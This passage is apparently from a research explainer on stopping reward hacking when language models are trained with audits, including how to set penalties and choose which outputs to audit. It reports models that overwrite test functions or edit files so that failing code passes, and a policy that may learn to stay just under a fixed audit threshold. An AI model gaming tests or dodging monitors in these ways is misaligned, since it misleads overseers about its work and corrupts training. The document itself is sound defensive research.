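Later work has narrowed the result. *Adam Converges Without Any Modification On Update Rules* (2026) points out that Reddi and colleagues choose the problem after the settings, whereas practitioners tune the settings for a given problem. With suitable settings, unmodified Adam reaches at least the neighbourhood of a solution. Other settings can make it diverge, and the range of such settings grows with the number of batches in the data. *On the Principles Behind Neural Network Optimizers* (2026) adds that the boundary between safe and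 dangerous settings depends on the batch size. Neither paper is about audits, but the table above follows the same pattern, since a β₂ that works at one audit rate can fail at a lower one.

Dereich and colleagues show that Adam keeps some bias even with good settings. On a class of simple problems whose data take two values, it reaches the exact solution only if the data are symmetrically distributed. Weighted audits produce very asymmetric gradients, with many small pushes one way and a few large ones the other. The bias adds an error proportional to (1 − β₂) / M, where M is the batch size. For M = 32 and β₂ = 0.95 this is 1/640, which is usually less than the error from the step size. It becomes important only when the step size falls below about 1/400,000. These figures leave out constants that depend on the data, and the theory covers much simpler problems than training a language model.

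### Weights that fade in large networks

A weight can also lose its effect without any cap. Byrd and Lipton (2018), in *What is the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning?*, trained neural network classifiers with more weight on some examples than others. The weights changed the results early in training. Once a network could separate the training examples, the effect shrank with each further pass through the data. L2 regularisation, which penalises large parameters, and batch normalisation partly restored the effect, but dropout did not.

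This can happen because a weight has the same effect on the loss as a fixed shift in the margin z, which measures how clearly the network classifies an example correctly. When z is large, the usual loss is about e^(−z). A weight w changes it to w × e^(−z), which equals e^(−(z − ln w)), so a weight of 100 has the same effect as reducing the margin by 4.6. That is a large change when margins are around 5 and a small one when they are around 50. *Understanding the role of importance weighting for deep learning* (Xu, Ye and Ruan, 2021) gives a formal account in terms of margins and the solutions that gradient descent tends to find.

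*Understand the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning on Dataset Shift* (2025) repeated the test on simple two-dimensional data and on images, and again found that the effect of weighting was strong early in training and then faded. *A Short Survey on Importance Weighting for Machine Learning* (2024) describes attempts to overcome the problem, including a method called importance tempering.

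These experiments trained repeatedly on a fixed set of examples. GRPO generates new outputs at every step, so the network can't keep fitting the same audited examples until their weights stop mattering, and the finding probably applies only weakly. It applies more directly to the small classifier that predicts which outputs are hacks. If a program trains that classifier for many passes on weighted audited outputs, the weights may have very little effect.

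### What to log during training

One way to check whether the training algorithm applies the full weight is to measure the share of steps in which the program clips the gradient. The overall share can be misleading. In the example with one audited batch in ten, only 10% of steps exceed the threshold, but those are the steps with the corrections. The program should therefore record the share separately for batches with and without caught hacks, together with the gradient's length before clipping.

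The lowest advantage in each batch shows whether normalisation is capping the penalty. When the program divides advantages by their standard deviation, the lowest possible value is −(n − 1)/√n, where n is the number of values normalised together. For groups of eight, this is about −2.47. If the lowest advantage stays near this limit, the program is normalising this way and a larger weight will change nothing. The experiment with a constant expected fine did not divide by the standard deviation, and its lowest advantage was −28.7, so the large fines did reach the gradient.

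The most informative measurement compares the realised push on hacks with the intended one. The program takes one batch, audits every passing output, and computes the advantages that a full audit would give. It then draws random audits for the same batch many times, runs its own reward and normalisation code on each draw, and averages the hacks' advantages. The repeated draws need no new audits because they reuse the full audit's verdicts. For the group with four hacks, the push is meant to change from +0.468 to −0.468 but falls only to +0.016, which is 48% of the intended change.

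Li and colleagues used the starting model to compute the push for 39 runs. In 33 of them, the sign of the push correctly predicted whether hacking would nearly disappear or persist, but its size did not show which audit design would work best. The calculation leaves out clipping and the optimizer. When they tried to include the first step of Adam, the results were too noisy to use.

To check the optimizer, a program can instead compare how far the parameters move in steps with and without caught hacks. If the gradient is 100 times larger in the steps with caught hacks but the parameters move only a few times farther, the optimizer is removing most of the weight's effect.

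## Choosing which outputs to audit and what reward a caught one gets

Random audits with large weights are meant to give, on average, the same update as a full audit. Li and colleagues also tested a design that uses no weights, audits the groups where hacking gains most, and gives every caught hack the same moderate reward. Its average update differs from that of a full audit, but the update depends little on chance, and no reward has to be so low that normalisation would cap its effect.

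### Why the failure reward is not enough

A caught hack has failed the task, so the obvious choice is to give it the same reward as an honest failure. Let b be that reward and a the reward for passing. In a group where every passing output is a hack, a reward of b stops the update from making hacks more likely but doesn't make them less likely. A reward of 2b − a, which is as far below b as a is above it, reverses the update exactly. Li and colleagues call this the reflected penalty.

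To prove it, take a group of K outputs in which k are hacks and the rest are honest failures with reward b.

1. Without an audit, the group's average reward is b + (a − b) × k/K. Each hack has an advantage of (a − b) × (K − k)/K, and each failure has −(a − b) × k/K.
2. Suppose the program audits all k hacks and gives each a reward of c. The same sums apply with c in place of a, so each hack now has (c − b) × (K − k)/K and each failure has −(c − b) × k/K.
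3. If c = b, every advantage is zero and the group contributes nothing to the update.
4. If c = 2b − a, then c − b = −(a − b), and every advantage is the exact opposite of what it was.

The table applies this to Li and colleagues' LeetCode environment, a set of programming problems with a replaceable run_tests() function. Code earns 0.5 for compiling and another 3 for passing the tests, so a is 3.5, b is 0.5 and the reflected penalty is −2.5. The group has four hacks and twelve honest failures, and the program audits all four hacks.

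| Reward for a caught hack | Hack's advantage | Hack's advantage after division by the spread |
|---|---|---|
| 3.5 (as if no audit) | +2.25 | +1.68 |
| 2 | +1.13 | +1.68 |
| 0.5 | 0 | 0 |
| −2.5 | −2.25 | −1.68 |
| −11.5 | −9 | −1.68 |

The last column takes only three values because the spread of rewards scales with the gap between hacks and failures. With group normalisation, all that matters in such a group is whether the reward for a caught hack is above or below b. A partial discount, such as 2 instead of 3.5, has no effect. A mild penalty works as well as a heavy one, and in a single LeetCode run a reward of −0.25 also suppressed hacking.

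The failure reward works better when some outputs in the group are correct, because correct answers raise the average. In a group with two hacks, two correct answers and twelve failures, a reward of 0.5 for the caught hacks gives them an advantage of −0.375 before division. The problem is therefore worst on prompts the policy can't yet solve, where every passing output is a hack.

Even auditing every passing output didn't reliably end hacking when caught hacks got the failure reward. In three LeetCode runs, hacks made up 21.1%, 1.4% and 8.4% of outputs in the last ten of 40 steps. With a reward of −2.5 for caught hacks, there were none in any of the three runs.

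Solutions that overwrite the tests but would have passed the real ones anyway help to explain the difference. They count as correct and keep the full reward of 3.5, which makes overwriting more likely on every prompt, including those where the solution is wrong. Under the failure reward, 43.0%, 1.8% and 15.1% of late outputs defined their own tests, compared with at most 0.12% under the reflected penalty.

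### Where an uncaught hack gains most

GRPO compares each output with the rest of its group, so a hack gains most when few others pass. If a group of K outputs has k passing ones and the rest share one reward, a passing output deviates from the average by (a − b) × (K − k)/K. The standard deviation is (a − b) × √(k × (K − k) / (K × (K − 1))). Dividing one by the other gives the normalised advantage of an uncaught hack:

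A = √((K − 1) × (K − k) / (K × k)).

Auditing every passing output in the group takes k audits. If all k are hacks, the reflected penalty changes each one's advantage from +A to −A. The push on the hacks, which is the sum of their advantages divided by the group size, falls by 2 × k × A / K. Each audit therefore lowers it by 2A / K. For a group of 16:

| Passing outputs | Advantage of an uncaught hack | Fall in the push per audit |
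|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.75 | 0.47 |
| 2 | 2.56 | 0.32 |
| 4 | 1.68 | 0.21 |
| 8 | 0.97 | 0.12 |
| 12 | 0.56 | 0.07 |
| 16 | 0 | 0 |

An audit has nearly seven times the effect in a group with one passing output as in a group with twelve. When all 16 outputs pass, they get the same reward. If they are also all hacks or all correct, hacks gain nothing and audits change nothing.

Passing outputs in groups with few passes are also more likely to be hacks, because few passes often mean that the problem is hard. In the first five steps of the LeetCode runs, between 55% and 63% of audits caught a hack when the program started with the groups that had the fewest passes, compared with between 44% and 46% when it took groups in random order.

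Sakib, Ahmed and Rahman measured noise on fixed records of software engineering work and recommended auditing groups with more passes. They wanted to estimate the full-audit update with as little noise as possible, whereas the calculation above identifies where a hack would otherwise gain most.

### Low-pass budgeted audits

Li and colleagues call their rule for spending the audits low-pass budgeted audits. At each training step, the program does the following:

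1. It runs the cheap check on every output and counts the passing outputs in each group.
2. It sets the budget to a fixed share p of all passing outputs in the batch.
3. It sorts the groups that have at least one passing output, with the fewest passes first, and breaks ties at random.
4. It audits every passing output in each group, in that order, for as long as the next whole group fits in the budget.
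5. When a group doesn't fit, it audits that whole group with a probability equal to the remaining budget divided by the group's number of passes, and then stops.
6. It gives each caught hack a reward of 2b − a and leaves all other rewards alone.

Suppose a batch has six groups with 1, 2, 2, 4, 6 and 9 passing outputs, and the budget is a third of the 24 passes, or 8 audits. The program audits the groups with 1, 2 and 2 passes, which takes five audits. The next group needs four, but only three are left, so the program audits it with a probability of 3/4. It doesn't audit the two largest groups.

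The next table shows the total push on hacks over this batch, assuming all 24 passing outputs are hacks, each group has 16 outputs, and the program divides by the spread.

| Audit design | Average number of audits | Reward for a caught hack | Total push on hacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| No audits | 0 | – | +2.24 |
| Fewest passes first | 8 | −2.5 | −0.14 |
| Fewest passes first | 8 | 0.5 | +1.05 |
| Each group with a chance of 1/3 | 8 | −2.5 | +0.75 |
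| Fewest passes first | 2.4 | −2.5 | +1.33 |
| Every passing output | 24 | −2.5 | −2.24 |

With eight audits, the push turns negative only if the program combines the reflected penalty with the low-pass order, and then only slightly. A budget of 10% is far too small.

Li and colleagues prove that the order is the best possible under certain conditions. They treat the problem as a fractional knapsack problem, in which you may take part of an item. Let d(k) be the average fall in the push per audit used on a group with k passes. The total fall is the sum of d(k) over all the audits. If d(k) never rises with k, moving an audit from a low-pass group to a high-pass one can't increase the total, so no other order does better. The rule in step 5 makes it possible to use, on average, only part of the audits a group needs.

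The theorem covers designs that audit whole groups, choose them only by their pass counts, and give every caught hack the same reward. Real groups mix hacks and correct answers, so d(k) may not fall steadily. Li and colleagues therefore compared the rule with the best design of this kind on 72 samples of about 1,000 prompts each, using two measures of the push. The rule was the best design in 123 of the 144 comparisons and within 0.0005 of the best in the others.

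A stronger push at a given moment doesn't guarantee better training, though. Li and colleagues tried a rule that audited parts of groups and produced a more negative push throughout the run. Under that rule, 47.8% of late outputs were hacks, compared with 31.3% under low-pass audits. Both runs had a 20% budget and started from a model that had already trained for 120 steps without audits. The same budget nearly eliminated hacking in runs that started from step 80, so starting audits later may make them less effective.

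The low-pass order also rarely checks groups where most outputs pass, so it can miss hacks there. In the LeetCode runs with the failure reward, hacking spread until over 80% of hacks were in groups with at least 12 passes out of 16, up from about half. The lowest-pass groups then held no more hacks than randomly chosen groups. With the reflected penalty, hacking disappeared within about ten steps, before it could spread this way.

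### Results in two environments

The LeetCode experiments used Qwen3-4B, a 4-billion-parameter model, and trained only a small set of added parameters, with 16 prompts and 16 outputs per prompt. Every run lasted 40 steps and started from the same model, about 24% of whose outputs were hacks. The audit budget was 33% of passing outputs. The table gives the range over three runs, except for the setting without audits, which was run once.

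| Audit design (reward of −2.5 for a caught hack) | Hacks in the last ten steps | Audits in 40 steps |
|---|---|---|
| No audits | 53.4% | 0 |
| Single passing outputs at random | 45.6–55.8% | about 2,650 |
| Whole groups in random order | 36.3–51.7% | 2,451–2,714 |
| Whole groups, fewest passes first | 0–0.2% | 1,314–1,385 |

Low-pass auditing used about half as many audits as the random designs, mainly because it stopped the hacking. All the designs could audit the same share of passing outputs, so when hacking disappeared and fewer outputs passed, fewer audits were allowed. With random groups, hacking spread and outputs kept passing, so the audits continued.

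On new problems, models trained with random groups still hacked in 49% to 62% of their answers, while models trained with low-pass audits hacked in at most 0.3%. Both kinds of model solved about the same number of problems, and each got about 60% right on the hardest third of an unseen set, so hacks seem to have replaced honest failures rather than correct answers.

A separate comparison varied only the correction value. At each step, the program audited the eight groups with the fewest passes. With the failure reward, 46.4% of late outputs were hacks, no better than the 42.5% with eight random groups. With the reflected penalty, 0.04% were hacks. There was one run of each kind, but the gap is very large.

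In Countdown-Code, the arithmetic task with editable files, Li and colleagues trained all the parameters of Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct on 32 prompts with eight outputs each. The audit budget was 28%, and a caught hack got −0.8, which is 2 × 0.2 − 1.2. In one run of each kind, hacks made up 0.08% of late outputs with low-pass audits and 50.1% with random groups. Here hacking did reduce accuracy, since the model trained with low-pass audits solved 5.3 percentage points more of the new problems than the one trained with random groups.

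### Trading audits for a heavier penalty

Becker's argument suggests that a program with few audits should raise the penalty. Li and colleagues tried this on LeetCode. At a budget of 20%, low-pass audits with a reward of −2.5 for caught hacks still worked, and hacks made up 0.12% and 0.27% of late outputs in two runs. At 10%, the same audits failed because there were too few audited groups to outweigh the missed hacks, which left hacks at 40.2% and 45.0% of late outputs. Another run at 10% lowered the reward for caught hacks to −11.5.

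The heavier penalty reduced hacking only temporarily. The rate fell to 2.0% around steps 16 to 20, which would have looked like success if the run had stopped there, but it rose to 10.2% by steps 36 to 40. When Li and colleagues continued the run with a fresh optimizer, hacking reached 44.9% within ten steps.

Normalisation limits the effect of a heavier penalty. In a fully audited group where all passing outputs are hacks, rewards of −11.5 and −2.5 for a caught hack produce the same normalised advantages, as the earlier table shows. The size matters in mixed groups, but a heavier penalty also makes the policy learn less from correct answers. In the group with two hacks, two correct answers and twelve failures, lowering the reward from −2.5 to −11.5 moves each hack's advantage from −1.94 to −2.49 and cuts each correct answer's advantage from +1.94 to +0.95.

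Multiplying the correction after normalisation avoids this limit. Li and colleagues fully audited a sample of prompts and found that a full audit changed the push 3.1 times as much as low-pass audits at 10% did. They then multiplied the change in each audited group's normalised advantages by 3.1. In the single run with this multiplier, late hacking was 0.04%, and the run used a third as many audits as low-pass audits at 33%, not counting those used on the sample. The larger correction made up for less frequent audits in this run, but only because Li and colleagues applied it after normalisation and measured how large it needed to be.

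A heavy penalty can also change which outputs the program should check. When it selects at random, catching one hack in each of many groups limits the advantages of the uncaught hacks in those groups, while auditing a few whole groups doesn't affect the others. In two pairs of runs with a reward of −11.5 for caught hacks and an audit probability of 0.4, late hacking was 39 and 32 percentage points lower with single-output audits than with whole-group audits, though one of the single-output runs still ended at 13.7%. With a reward of 0, auditing whole groups led to slightly less hacking on average over three pairs, but the difference could be chance.

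### What the unbiased corrections cost

The two unbiased corrections, weighted rewards and the whole-group correction, also suppressed hacking, but they reduced accuracy in Countdown-Code. Models trained with weighted rewards were 6 to 12 percentage points less accurate than models trained with low-pass audits, which are unweighted. Models trained with the whole-group correction were 8.0 to 11.5 points less accurate than the low-pass models on 1,000 new problems, in three pairs of runs.

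The runs with low-pass audits used normalisation and the runs with weighted rewards didn't, but this difference doesn't explain the gap. In two repeats without normalisation, low-pass audits still led weighted rewards by 9.4 and 14.0 points. Outputs grew longer without normalisation, and in one of these repeats 18.7% of answers contained no result.

Unfinished answers don't explain the loss of accuracy from the whole-group correction either. In one run, 23.4% of answers contained no result, but only 7 of the 1,863 cut-off answers became correct when the model was allowed to continue them. In the other two runs, few answers were unfinished, but the model was still about 10 points less accurate on complete answers.

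Li and colleagues attribute these losses to noise because full audits, which both corrections imitate, reduce accuracy only slightly. With 28% as many audits, low-pass auditing did 2.1 points worse than full auditing in one pair of runs, the same in another and 2.2 points better in the third.

To reduce noise in the whole-group correction, one run audited groups with fewer passes more often. It solved 6.8 points more problems than the uniform version and came within 1.2 points of the result with low-pass audits. Li and colleagues chose the audit probabilities using a sample of 5,250 fully audited outputs, more than three times the 1,498 audits in the run. Someone who can run only a limited number of audits would need a way to set the probabilities with fewer audits.

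In LeetCode, accuracy did not detectably fall in three runs with the whole-group correction, though hacking ended at 3.4% in one of them. This is weak evidence that noise is harmless there, because accuracy barely changed even when half of all outputs were hacks.

Better selection could reduce the number of audits further. An idealised rule used the true verdicts in advance to skip groups where an audit would change nothing. It matched low-pass audits on hacking and accuracy with 648 audits instead of 1,403. Real programs don't have the verdicts in advance, but a classifier that predicts hacks well could achieve part of this reduction.

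### Projected audit correction

Projected audit correction, which Moya and colleagues add to the update, is also designed to protect correct answers. Let g be the direction that makes passing the cheap check more likely, and h the direction that makes hacks more likely. Subtracting a multiple of h from the update makes hacks rarer. But hacks pass the check, so g and h usually overlap, and the subtraction can also make correct answers rarer.

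Moya and colleagues first remove the overlap,

h⊥ = h − (h·g / |g|²) × g,

and then update the policy along g − λ × h⊥, where λ sets the strength of the correction. Since h⊥ is at right angles to g, the probability of passing grows as fast as it would have without the correction. A passing output is either correct or a hack, so whatever the correction takes from hacks goes to correct answers.

In a policy with two parameters, suppose that g = (1, 0) and h = (0.5, 0.3). The table shows how fast each probability changes at that moment.

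| Update | Hacks | Correct answers | All passing outputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| No correction | +0.50 | +0.50 | +1.00 |
| Subtracting 4 × h | −0.86 | −0.14 | −1.00 |
| Subtracting 4 × h⊥ | +0.14 | +0.86 | +1.00 |
| Subtracting 10 × h⊥ | −0.40 | +1.40 | +1.00 |

Hacks become rarer only if the correction outweighs the pull of the reward:

λ × |h⊥|² > h·g.

In the example, λ must be greater than about 5.6. If h points exactly along g, nothing remains after the projection, so no λ is large enough.

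If the correction stays strong enough throughout training, the share q of hacks among passing outputs has an upper limit:

q(t) ≤ e^(−λκt) × q(0) + (D / 4λκ) × (1 − e^(−λκt)).

Here D is an upper limit on how strongly the reward favours hacks, and κ measures how much of h remains after the projection, relative to the current share of hacks. The effect of the starting share of hacks fades, but a remainder of at most D / 4λκ persists as long as the reward favours hacks.

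The guarantee assumes exact gradients, audits that cover every hack the policy can produce, and a cheap check that never rejects a correct answer. Auditing only some hacks can be enough if their combined gradient points in roughly the same direction as the gradient of all hacks. In the digit task, auditing a quarter of the passing outputs worked nearly as well as auditing all of them. But in a simulation with a small neural policy, auditing a small fixed part of the hacks, without weights, left the probability of hacking high.

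The method did badly in Li and colleagues' Countdown-Code test. With single random audits at 28%, hacks rose to 64.8% of late outputs, and 18.1% were correct. Without the projection, 15.2% of late outputs were hacks. The projection does not change the pull towards passing, which also favoured hacks in this environment.

This was not a clean test of the original method, because its projection ruined the policy within one step, so Li and colleagues adapted it to Adam's scaling of the parameters. The method's guarantee doesn't cover the adapted version, which they ran only once. Still, a method that depends on precise gradient directions may not work when moved from a half-billion-parameter model on a digit task to full training of a larger one.

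### Auditing the outputs that look suspicious

A program can also choose outputs by how suspicious they look. Wang and colleagues tested this in the setting of their experiment with a constant expected fine. They added a second cheap reward model from a different family, and the program audited an answer whenever the main cheap model's score exceeded the second model's by more than a threshold. They set the threshold to select 5% of the starting model's answers and used a fine of 20, the same fine as in the runs with random audits at 5%.

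Over three runs, the model trained with targeted audits won 73.1% of comparisons with the starting model, compared with 70.9% for the model trained with random audits at 5%. The difference could be chance, since its 95% interval runs from −1.0 to +5.3 points. Targeting also led to more audits than planned, because the two cheap models disagreed more often as the policy changed, and the program ended up auditing 8.2% of answers. Per thousand audits, the win rate rose by 0.26 points with targeting and 0.28 points without it.

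Targeting still looks better by win rate than random audits at a rate of 20%, which took 2.4 times as many audits and won only 71.4% of comparisons. But the random audits did better on the gold reward, the score that the audits use. It reached 1.90 with random audits at 20% and ended at 1.67 with targeted audits, the same as with no audits.

A fixed threshold also trains the policy to keep its answers below it, even if the policy has no information about the threshold. An answer just above the threshold risks a penalty, while a similar answer just below it keeps its original score, so updates favour the lower one. Economists see the same pattern in tax data, where taxpayers bunch just below a threshold that would raise their tax.

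Wang and colleagues applied the economists' test to the answers produced after step 100. They fitted a smooth curve to the disagreement scores outside a narrow window just below the threshold, then compared the number of answers inside the window with the number the curve predicted. The window contained 3.7% more answers than predicted with targeted audits and 0.1% more with random audits. The difference of 3.6 percentage points has a 95% interval from −0.2 to +7.6, so it may be due to chance. The rising audit rate also shows that the policy was not avoiding audits on a large scale.

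### A procedure for choosing

The evidence for any recipe is narrow. Li and colleagues tested models of 3 and 4 billion parameters in two environments, for 40 training steps that began after hacking had appeared. They don't know whether hacking would return in longer training. Wang and colleagues tested models of 1 to 2 billion parameters. In all of these experiments, the audit was accurate or served as the definition of quality.

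Within those limits, someone setting up audited training could proceed as follows:

1. **Test the audit.** Have people examine some outputs that passed the audit and some that failed it. If one kind of hack always gets through, fix the audit first, since no choice of rate or penalty can make up for it.
2. **Audit everything if you can afford it.** A full audit with the reflected penalty removed hacking in every LeetCode run and left almost none in Countdown-Code, and it leaves no noise from sampling.
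3. **Set the reward for a caught hack to 2b − a.** If honest failures have different rewards, b can be the usual one. Check that caught hacks have negative advantages after normalisation.
4. **Choose a rate by calculation.** Fully audit the outputs for about 1,000 prompts, then use the repeated draws described earlier to estimate the push on hacks at several audit rates. If the push is positive, raise the rate. Li and colleagues recorded such a prediction before 16 of their runs, and 13 came out as predicted. The other three ended between the thresholds for success and failure.
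5. **Spend the audits on whole groups, fewest passes first.** In LeetCode, a budget of 20% was enough and 10% was not, but the limit will differ between tasks and rise as hacking becomes common. Start before it does.
6. **If the budget is too small for that, multiply the correction after normalisation.** Use the fully audited sample to set the multiplier. Then keep watching the run, because this approach has worked in only a single run of 40 steps.
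7. **Keep some audits random.** Draw a few from all passing outputs, including those in groups where nearly everything passes, and use them only to measure hacking. If 60 random audits find no hack, the share of hacks among passing outputs is probably below 5%.
8. **Watch more than the hack rate.** Record the number of audits per step, the length of outputs and the accuracy on new problems. In Li and colleagues' runs, the hack rate and the accuracy during training both missed outputs that were growing too long to finish.
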